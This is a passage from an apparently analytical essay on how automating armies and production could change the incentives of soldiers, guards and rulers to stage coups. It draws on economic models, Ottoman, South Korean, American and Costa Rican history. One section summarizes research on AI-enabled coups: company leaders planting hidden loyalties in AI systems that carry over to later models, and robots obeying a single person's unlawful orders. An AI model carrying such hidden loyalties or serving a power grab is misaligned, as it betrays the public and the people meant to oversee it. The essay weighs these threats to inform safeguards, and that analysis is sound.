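This explains the earlier limit of about 5%. If a coup has a greater chance of success than that, the guards would do better by attempting one even if the owners gave them everything the machines produce in the final year. Promising more money in later years would not help, because the owners cannot bind themselves to pay it. Both sides lose, since a coup disrupts the economy and a binding promise would have avoided it.

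The model probably overstates what ordinary soldiers would gain. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a military government never dismisses a serving soldier. But generals who captured an automated economy could also order robots, and then dismiss their troops as easily as the old owners could. A private who foresaw this would expect much less than 10,000 a year from a coup and could be bought off for less, though a colonel who expected to become one of the new owners could not.

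### Paying for a slower change

The limit depends on how much the owners can pay before the guards become powerless, and the year in the formula is only a unit of time. If robots could replace the whole force within a month, the owners could offer only a month's output, and the limit would fall from about 5% to about 0.4%. Savings would help only if the owners kept them where the guards could not seize them.

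A gradual change gives the owners more years in which to pay the guards. Suppose machines take over the guards' posts a few at a time, so that the chance of a successful coup falls steadily from 30% to zero. Each year's pay has to cover what the guards would normally lose by delaying a coup, plus what they lose because a coup next year will be less likely to work. The table applies this to the same example, with payroll as a percentage of output.

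| How the guards lose the power to stage a coup | Payroll in the first year | Payroll in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| They never lose it | 29 | 29 |
| Over 30 years, by 1 percentage point a year | 47 | 20 |
| Over 10 years, by 3 percentage points a year | 83 | 57 |
| All at once, next year | 564 | 564 |

Owners must pay guards more when the guards are losing their power than when their jobs are secure. Owners could afford to replace them over ten years, but would have to pay them more than half of output in each of those years. If a coup had only about a 2% chance of success, as today's military budgets imply, owners could dismiss all the guards next year for a little over a third of one year's output. Dividing or watching the guards beforehand, to reduce their chance of success, therefore saves far more when they are replaced than in an ordinary year.

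The guards might not know when they will be disbanded. In another version of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that disbandment has the same probability each year. If that probability is one in ten, the limit rises only from about 5% to about 8%. The rise is small because the country still needs this army against a foreign enemy and cannot disband it even after a failed coup, so plotters have little to lose. If the owners could dismiss failed plotters at once and hire others, the limit would be about 36% by the same reasoning.

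Owners might prefer to keep their plans to replace the guards secret. Guards who suspected nothing would go on accepting the ordinary loyalty wage until the robots appeared. But if they discovered a hidden robot factory, they would assume that they were about to be replaced, and the wage needed to keep them loyal could jump overnight from 29% of output to several times output. Owners with no such plan would have trouble proving it, because a factory that makes delivery drones can probably make armed ones.

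Giving the guards a permanent share of the machines would be a more durable solution. A stake that paid each guard about 2,800 a year for life, or 28% of output in total, would be worth as much to them as the coup and would cost the owners slightly less than they already pay. However, once robots defended the owners, the guards could collect only what the owners chose to give them.

Iran's experience suggested paying guards in wages, because soldiers with their own assets are hard to control. But when guards are about to lose their jobs, having their own assets would make the owners' promises to them believable. The owners could place the guards' shares abroad, or build the robots to require orders from several people, including some chosen by the former guards.

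### Three sultans and the Janissaries

Ottoman sultans tried several times to replace their own guards, the Janissaries, an infantry corps that dated from the late fourteenth century. For a long time the state recruited them mainly by taking boys from Christian families, converting them to Islam and training them as the sultan's household troops. By the eighteenth century many were craftsmen and shopkeepers who were paid as members of the corps. About 114,000 people drew Janissary pay in 1811, and only a fraction of them ever went to war.

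*The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions* counts 19 uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1826, mostly by soldiers. Six of them deposed a sultan. The first came in 1622, when the Janissaries dethroned and killed Osman II, who blamed them for a failed siege and planned to replace them with a new army raised in Anatolia.

Selim III got further. In the 1790s he began to build a separate Western-style army, the New Order, and a new treasury to pay for it. In 1806 he sent 24,000 men into Thrace, the region west of the capital, to set up barracks. Janissary garrisons and local magnates resisted, and in September he called the troops back.

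The following May, auxiliary soldiers in the forts on the Bosphorus killed a commander and marched into the city, and other soldiers and civilians joined them. Selim abolished the new army and let the rebels kill eleven of his statesmen, but his cousin still replaced him on the throne four days after the revolt began.

Accounts differ on what set off the revolt. *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions* points to rumours that the auxiliaries would have to wear New Order uniforms. *Vaka-yi selimiyye or the Selimiyye incident*, a thesis, concludes that the government almost certainly never tried to impose the uniforms. It argues that the soldiers rebelled because the government tried to station New Order troops in their forts. If that is right, the old guards rebelled when their replacements were about to move in.

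Mahmud II became sultan in 1808 after further fighting over the throne, and his grand vizier soon started another new corps. In November, after rumours that the government would abolish them, the Janissaries killed the grand vizier and besieged the palace. Mahmud fought back with 4,000 to 5,000 loyal troops and the guns of the fleet. He kept his throne, partly because there was no other heir, but had to give up the new corps.

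For the next eighteen years Mahmud avoided a decisive fight. In 1821 he proposed European drill for all troops but backed down when the Janissaries objected. The same year he let some of their officers attend the imperial council. He enlarged the artillery, which had sided with the Janissaries in 1808, and paid it better. He protected capable commanders, including Ağa Hüseyin, a former head of the Janissaries. In 1825 he appointed a chief religious authority who he thought would help him manage the clergy. According to a French observer, he also stored 50,000 Belgian muskets in the palace.

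In May 1826 Mahmud announced a corps of about 8,000 musketeers and recruited them from the Janissaries. Each company in the capital would supply 150 men, who were to receive regular wages and be promoted by merit. The agreement had 209 signatures, about 140 of them from Janissary officers. Drill began on 12 June, and two days later the Janissaries revolted.

This time the artillery refused to join the Janissaries. One chronicler put the sultan's force at more than 10,000, and the Janissaries may have had only about 3,000 fighters. On 15 June gunners shelled their barracks at close range and set them on fire. Mahmud then abolished the corps, and thousands of its members died in the fighting or by execution.

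### What the Ottoman cases can show

The sultans' opponents acted when they saw replacement coming, as the theory predicts. The revolt of 1826 also shows that guards may act even when they are likely to fail. In the model, soldiers about to lose their posts give up little by trying and failing, so they should try even when success is unlikely, unless someone pays them not to. Real plotters risk death, but the Janissaries revolted anyway, perhaps because they had won so often that they overestimated their chances.

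The contrast between Selim and Mahmud shows only that neither outcome was inevitable. Mahmud had loyal artillery, support from the clergy, firmer control of the provinces, no rival heir and peace with Iran, and no one can tell from two cases which mattered most. Comparing Mahmud's own two attempts is a little better because the ruler is the same, but they were eighteen years apart.

The 1807 uprising also had causes beyond the army. *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions* traces it to economic crisis, rivalry among officials and popular anger at the government's failures in war, and rejects the older account of a fight between reformers and reactionaries. Historians also disagree about whether Mahmud spent eighteen years planning to destroy the Janissaries or took an opportunity when it came. Palace chroniclers wrote much of the surviving record, and any sultan who wanted to replace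 the corps but never dared to try is missing from it.

Mahmud's substitutes were people, so he and his successors still had to keep soldiers loyal. Guards facing replacement by robots would have more to fear, because robots that obeyed the owners could make the whole profession unnecessary. The change also left the Ottoman state weaker abroad, and within four months Russia had forced it to accept a treaty on Russian terms. Owners who dismissed their guards before the machines were ready would run the same risk.

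### Machines that obey one person

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study when a ruler would no longer need guards. A head of state with machines loyal to them alone could stage a coup without persuading anyone to take part, and could afterwards replace even the people who had helped.

Forethought describes several routes to this. A head of state could press for military robots that follow his or her orders even when they break the law, perhaps during a war, when there was little time for debate. Someone at an AI company, most likely its chief executive, could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which those systems would then build into the next generation. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable AI could use it to hack an army's robots or design their own weapons.

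Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. If a small robot force could succeed in the same way, human guards would lose their power over the owners long before machines had replaced them all. Guards who understood this would have reason to act against the first robot units while there were still few of them.

Automating production first would also make it easier to build a robot army in secret. Forethought notes that raising a private army now takes many people and a long time, so somebody would notice and stop it. If machines already ran the mines, chip plants and factories, no workers would be there to notice. In one Forethought scenario, a government tries to break up a company that has built a huge robot workforce, and the chief executive has the robots make swarms of tiny drones that kill or disable key officials.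 The guards could demand to inspect the factories, but they might need the owners' AI to understand what they saw.

The argument depends on machines being able to fully replace human soldiers and on armies deploying them without adequate safeguards. Forethought expects armies to be cautious at first but thinks competition between states will erode that caution. Human guards might slow this process, because they would be testing the machines and would have a personal interest in finding faults. But they might also be the people a ruler most wanted to keep away from the tests.

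Some of Forethought's proposed safeguards would benefit guards. It recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, that orders pass through several officials, and that armies use AI from more than one company. Officers who had to approve orders to the robots would still be needed after the infantry was gone. Soldiers bargaining over their replacement could ask for a rule requiring this approval instead of money, though it would protect only those who kept a place in the chain of command.

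### The people who run the machines

Robot forces will need people, though perhaps not many, until machines can command, repair and redesign themselves. Suppose that 500 people in a country of 50 million could turn the machines against the owners with a 30% chance of success. The simplest version of the loyalty wage would give them about 29% of output, the same share that half a million soldiers had received. With the earlier square-root adjustment, their share falls to about 8% of output, which is still about 8,000 times the average income for each person.

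Most of these people would find it hard to reach a 30% chance. An operator who controls one group of drones can refuse an order or turn those drones around, but would need many colleagues to take a country. Owners could make this harder by requiring two people to approve each attack or by moving crews between bases. Mechanics could let the machines break down, but this would work like a slow strike and not put the mechanics in charge.

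Suppliers are a greater danger because one software update can reach every machine at once. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source of hidden loyalties. It also warns that a company far ahead of its competitors could become both the army's main supplier and the only organisation able to check its own work. An owner who bought robots to avoid depending on human guards might end up depending on the manufacturer instead.

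A supplier would keep its leverage as long as the weapons kept changing. Ryan, in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying that new capabilities may appear before an army has finished buying the previous generation. An owner who lost access to updates would soon have obsolete guards. If AI designed the updates, that leverage would pass to whoever the AI obeyed.

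Ukraine and Russia have set up separate drone organisations in the past few years. The US command that Ryan describes is to have its own personnel, budget and career paths for officers and enlisted soldiers. People who spend their working lives in one service tend to develop common interests, and a drone service could become a rival to the army, with the advantages and dangers that rival forces brought to earlier rulers.

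Suppliers also influence planning. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that SpaceX founder Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, will lead a Pentagon study of future warfare with former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Advising an army on what it will need gives companies far less power than controlling its machines would, but it does give them an early say in what the army buys.

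A smaller guard would probably be worse for everyone else. Half a million soldiers have relatives in every town, whereas 500 technicians might all live on a few bases. The technicians could more easily agree among themselves, and the owners could more easily watch and reward them. They would also expect AI to become able to do their jobs, and their reason to act would grow stronger as that approached.

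### How far armies had got by late 2026

By late 2026 armies were automating force while people still did most of the world's physical work. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. These drones let small crews attack from a distance, but they still need people to launch, supply and repair them.

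On 30 September the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, due to exist by 1 October 2027. The command is still a concept, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it without a new law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

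The US Army wants to speed up delivery of autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats, reconnaissance systems and machines that clear obstacles by fiscal year 2028. It is also expanding its career fields in robotics, The National Law Review reports, so its planners evidently expect to need more human specialists for some time.

International limits are at an early stage. The Straits Times reports that security experts in China and the United States have called for guardrails on military AI, including its use with nuclear weapons, while the two countries quarrel over AI policy.

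Police work is harder to automate than combat. A drone can kill a soldier in a trench, but police have to search flats, arrest suspects and clear squares without a massacre. Police forces use cameras, drones and software, but human officers still do most of this work.

Guards would nevertheless lose their leverage as soon as the owners' machines could defeat a mutiny, which could happen well before machines could do all the guards' work. Police officers might still have jobs after that, but they would have no more bargaining power than the people queuing to replace them.

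This suggests that the countries that lead in AI would automate force soon after production, probably within a few years and perhaps with no gap at all, since their armies have started early and have rivals to keep up with. The gap could last longer in countries that have to import their robots, because a ruler who distrusted the foreign supplier might prefer to keep human soldiers.

A short transition could still be unstable, because the faster guards lose the power to stage a coup, the more it costs to keep them loyal until that power is gone. A government that replaced its soldiers over thirty years could probably afford to keep them loyal, while one that tried to do it in two years would depend on secrecy, divisions among the soldiers, or their doubts that a coup would succeed.

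## Armed forces under elected governments

Most of the coups and mutinies described so far happened under dictators or in young democracies. Established democracies have a much better record. The United States has never had a military coup, and the last serious attempt in western Europe, in Spain in 1981, collapsed within a day. If soldiers in these countries obey for reasons unrelated to how much human work the economy needs, automating production might not make them dangerous.

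### What holds the army back now

Officers in established democracies learn early that elected politicians have the right to make bad decisions. The law professor Dan Maurer, in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025), describes a 2022 open letter in which eight former US defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, restated this norm. Norms like this do not depend on whether people or machines do the country's work, so they could survive automation. But norms can be vague. In a survey Maurer cites, 23 retired generals and admirals largely agreed that a norm keeps retired officers out of party politics, but disagreed about what it prohibits.

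Even without human workers, coup plotters still face prison under the law if they fail. The law also still helps officers guess what their colleagues will do, because most officers will probably follow whoever holds office legally.

Legislatures control the army's money. The US Constitution, for example, does not let Congress fund the army for more than two years at a time. This is a strong check as long as the money comes from millions of taxpayers, whom soldiers could not easily force to pay. Soldiers who held the machines would have an income that no legislature had voted for, as the armies of Pakistan and Myanmar already do from their companies.

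Many democracies also divide command. US state governors control the National Guard, a mostly part-time force, until the president calls it into federal service. Dividing command works a little like having rival units, and the division would survive as long as orders still have to pass through many people.

A coup in a rich democracy also offers soldiers little, because the economy they took over would depend on nurses, programmers and engineers who could strike, work badly or leave. In the earlier example, soldiers could take at most 40% of what people produced but everything that machines produced. Automation would therefore remove this restraint and weaken the legislature's control of money. Norms, law and divided command would then have to restrain soldiers who had much more to gain from a coup.

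### South Korea's night of martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, whose opponents controlled parliament, declared martial law on television. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by a vote. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, found that he had phoned the national police chief six times and that the chief had ordered a complete blockade (*Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, in English, The Asia Business Daily). Soldiers arrived by helicopter, and some broke windows to get into the main building. Some lawmakers climbed over fences and others never got in, but enough reached the chamber to vote to end martial law at about one in the morning. The cabinet lifted it before dawn.

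Yoon gave his generals clear orders, but the orders weakened as they passed down the ranks. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he has appealed. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026), the judges believed the generals who testified that he told them to break down the doors, firing guns if necessary, and drag people out. He also told Lee Jin-woo, the head of the Capital Defense Command, to carry on even if parliament voted, because he could declare martial law again.

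Kwak Jong-keun, the general who led the Special Warfare Command, passed the orders on. In The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*, one of his brigade commanders describes a call shortly before one o'clock in which Kwak said the president wanted the lawmakers dragged out and suggested cutting off the electricity if necessary. The Korea Times (2024) reported that Kwak also relayed the defence minister's demands to field commanders while telling them he was at his wit's end.

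Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that Lee had ordered him to enter the parliament building and pull out lawmakers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Martial Law Commander' Jo Seong-hyeon*. Cho told troops on their way there to wait at the north end of Seogang Bridge, across the river.

The police also obeyed only in part. Financial News (2025) reported that their national chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified he had already decided not to carry out an order to arrest lawmakers. His officers still blocked the gates. In the Seoul police control room, commanders disagreed about whether Yoon's decree banning political activity had legal force. The Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly* reports testimony that a deputy chief who had passed the bar exam said it did in an emergency. The city's police chief then gave the order by radio,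 so in this case respect for the law helped Yoon.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* states that various commanders refused orders and probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The courts' findings support a weaker claim. Several generals passed the orders on, and their subordinates carried them out slowly or in part. The Constitutional Court concluded that parliament could vote quickly because of citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police.

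Martial law ended before a strike could have done any economic damage, so the outcome did not depend on workers' leverage, which is encouraging for a democracy with automated production. But there is no sign that Yoon offered the troops a share of anything, and a president who controlled the output of machines could offer them a great deal. Forces closer to Yoon were also more willing to defend him. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports that he used presidential security forces to resist arrest weeks after his impeachment, one of the offences behind a seven-year sentence that the Supreme Court upheld in July.

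### What the trials teach officers

Soldiers in the next crisis will know that commanders who obeyed orders during martial law were sentenced to prison. *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a court gave five former commanders between nine and eighteen years for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians. Among them, Lee received fifteen years and Kwak nine.

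Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* (2026) reports that 15 of 56 people charged with insurrection had been acquitted at their first trials by early December. The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026) reports that in October judges cleared two former generals and six other former officers because prosecutors had not proved that they intended to subvert the constitution. On 19 November the Supreme Court narrowed the crime to require that defendants were at least willing to accept the undermining of the constitutional order. Knowing that it might happen is not enough. The ruling protects a soldier who believed the deployment was an exercise, but it also gives officers a reason not to ask what an order is for.

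Colonel Cho's case could discourage quiet resistance, because a conviction would show officers that stalling can also send them to prison. One special prosecutor decided not to charge him because his response had been passive or amounted to refusal. In August 2026 a second team indicted him. It argued that he had helped to send the troops while knowing there was no terrorist threat, and had not promptly ordered them back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* describes evidence that he told the waiting units to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons. The order could show restraint, or preparation for dragging lawmakers out by hand. His lawyers say that he mistook the deployment for a surprise drill and was deliberately passive.

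### American commanders and doubtful orders

In 2020 senior US officers firmly resisted President Donald Trump's wish to use troops against protesters. In June 2025 Trump sent Marines and California's National Guard to Los Angeles to support immigration raids, and in August he used Washington's National Guard in a federal takeover of the city's police. The troops deployed in both cases, and Maurer thought it was too early to know what senior commanders thought of the deployments.

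Open resistance came from state governments and judges. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Los Angeles deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the military from enforcing civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. That December the Supreme Court declined to let Trump deploy the Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit by Illinois continued. States and courts can therefore restrain a president without any soldier disobeying, as long as the president accepts the rulings.

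According to Maurer, a US officer may lawfully refuse an order only if it is illegal. An order can be immoral and still binding, although military writers often suggest otherwise. Illegality is hard to establish because the Insurrection Act lets the president use troops at home in some emergencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1827 that the president alone decides whether such an emergency exists.

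Military criminal law barely covers a top general who refuses a lawful order from the president. One article punishes disobeying a "superior commissioned officer", and another punishes disobeying an order from a member of the armed forces. The president and the defence secretary are civilians, so neither article covers their orders. Prosecutors would have to rely on vaguer charges, such as conduct unbecoming an officer, which they almost never use against disobedience.

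This gap gives little protection to anyone of lower rank. The president can replace the general with someone more compliant. Once the new general repeats the order, it comes from a superior officer, and a colonel who refuses it risks prosecution. If machines took over part of the force, a president would have fewer people to replace.

Maurer proposes a "safe harbor" law for the most senior officers. A commander who received an apparently unlawful or unconstitutional order, and could not persuade the president to change it, would have to report it promptly to Congress, for example to the leaders of the armed services committees. Officers who resigned in good faith would keep their retirement benefits. The law would give soldiers no power to arrest civilians.

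The legal scholar John Dehn, whom Maurer cites, objects that Congress cannot stop abuses as they happen and often lacks the will to try. South Korea's parliament acted in time because a single vote could end martial law, whereas a US president can veto an act of Congress. A deeper objection is that the law would invite generals to judge whether their president respects the constitution, and coup plotters often claim to be saving their country.

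Forethought wants similar duties for machines. It suggests training government AI systems to follow the law and not just instructions, keeping logs of what they do, and automatically flagging suspicious behaviour to courts or congressional committees. But someone would have to decide which laws the systems follow and how they judge a doubtful order, and Seoul's police commanders disagreed on that kind of question.

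### A force of citizens

A larger force would reduce how much each soldier could gain from a coup, but law and norms do not affect that gain. If soldiers seized everything the machines produced, each would get 100 times an equal share when the forces are 1% of the population, but only 5 times when they are 20%.

A force of that size is plausible. Finland, with about 5.6 million people, has close to 900,000 reservists, or around 16% of the population. Such a force would cost less in an automated economy than it does today, because training would not take people away from other work.

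Conscripts helped defeat a coup by four retired French generals, who seized Algiers in April 1961. President Charles de Gaulle told the army by radio and television not to obey them. Many conscripts listened, and the revolt collapsed within days.

Conscript armies have staged coups, as Turkey's did in 1960, 1971 and 1980 and Greece's did in 1967. A few professional officers can command a citizen army and keep most of the gains. A small unit with better drones might also defeat a much larger number of people with rifles, so citizens would need control of some of the machines too. Even without such a unit, a fifth of the population could decide to live well at the expense of the rest.

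A citizen force would also save the owners less than one might expect from the figures. In the earlier example, where a coup has a 30% chance of success, keeping a force of 1% loyal costs about 28% of output beyond what its members would receive in an equal division. If the chance of success stays the same, a force of 20% still costs about 22%, and the main difference is that the money reaches twenty times as many people.

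### A dividend for everyone

A public dividend would pay every citizen an equal share of what the machines produce. It could prevent poverty, but it would barely change the temptation to seize power for a small force that expects a new democracy to disband it.

In the earlier example, a coup would give each soldier 10,000. If citizens, including ex-soldiers, received nothing in a democracy, each soldier would gain the full 10,000. If the government gave citizens everything the machines produced, each would receive 100, and a soldier would still gain 9,900 from a coup.

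| Forces as a share of the population | Soldier's income after a coup | Gain if citizens receive nothing | Gain if citizens share everything equally | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 5% |
| 20% | 500 | 500 | 400 | 20% |

A dividend therefore does much more in a country that also has a citizen force. For soldiers whose jobs are secure, it even raises the loyalty wage slightly, from 2,850 to about 2,917 in the 1% example, because failed plotters would still have the dividend to live on.

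A dividend that gave people a secure income could also leave them with less reason to revolt, so the state might need fewer guards. It would also mean people could afford to protest if soldiers took over. But soldiers who seized the machines would control the dividend too, and promising to keep paying it might persuade most people to accept the coup.

### A foreign enemy

While a democracy needs its soldiers against a foreign enemy, they can believe its promises of future pay, so the government can spread the cost of their loyalty over many years. How much this helps depends on how long the threat is likely to last.

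Acemoglu and colleagues let the threat end each year with probability λ (lambda). Using the symbols from the earlier formulas, a democracy can afford to prevent a coup only if the coup's chance of success satisfies

γ ≤ ((1−β)(1−β(1−λ)) / (βλ)) · w(M)/(w(M)−a)

In the example with machines and a force of 1%, this limit is about 5% if the threat will be gone next year. It rises to 18% if the threat will last fifty years on average, and to 32% if it will last a century.

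South Korea does not fit this argument well. It has faced North Korea since 1948, yet its soldiers took power in 1961 and again in 1979–80. A ruler can also use a threat as a pretext. Yoon is appealing a 30-year sentence on charges that he ordered drone flights in 2024 to raise tension with the North and justify martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korea's trash-carrying balloons.

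In an automated economy, the promise would also be credible only while people defended the country better than machines could. Once robots could defend the border, the government could dismiss its soldiers even if the enemy was still there.

### Costa Rica without an army

In 1948 Costa Rica's congress annulled a presidential election that the opposition candidate, Otilio Ulate, had won. José Figueres, a landowner, led a rebellion that defeated the government within about six weeks. That December he abolished the army. The 1949 constitution banned a permanent army but allowed the country to raise troops for its defence or under an agreement among American states. A police force remained. Figueres handed the presidency to Ulate in November 1949, and no coup has overthrown a Costa Rican government since.

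Costa Rica's army had just lost a war, so it was in no position to resist being disbanded or to demand payment for accepting it. The country also had little tradition of military rule. Acemoglu and colleagues count only one coup there between 1891 and 1948.

Costa Rica also relied on foreign help. When exiles invaded from Nicaragua in December 1948 and again in January 1955, the Organization of American States intervened. In 1955 the United States sold the country four fighter planes for a dollar each.

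A country with an automated economy would find it harder to abolish its army as Costa Rica did. Costa Rica lived mainly on coffee and bananas, which were worth less to an invader than machines that produced everything would be. A foreign protector could demand a large share of the output, much as guards at home could. The police would have no armed rival within the country. Former soldiers could also be dangerous. President Jean-Bertrand Aristide disbanded Haiti's army in 1995, and ex-soldiers were among the rebels who drove him out in 2004.
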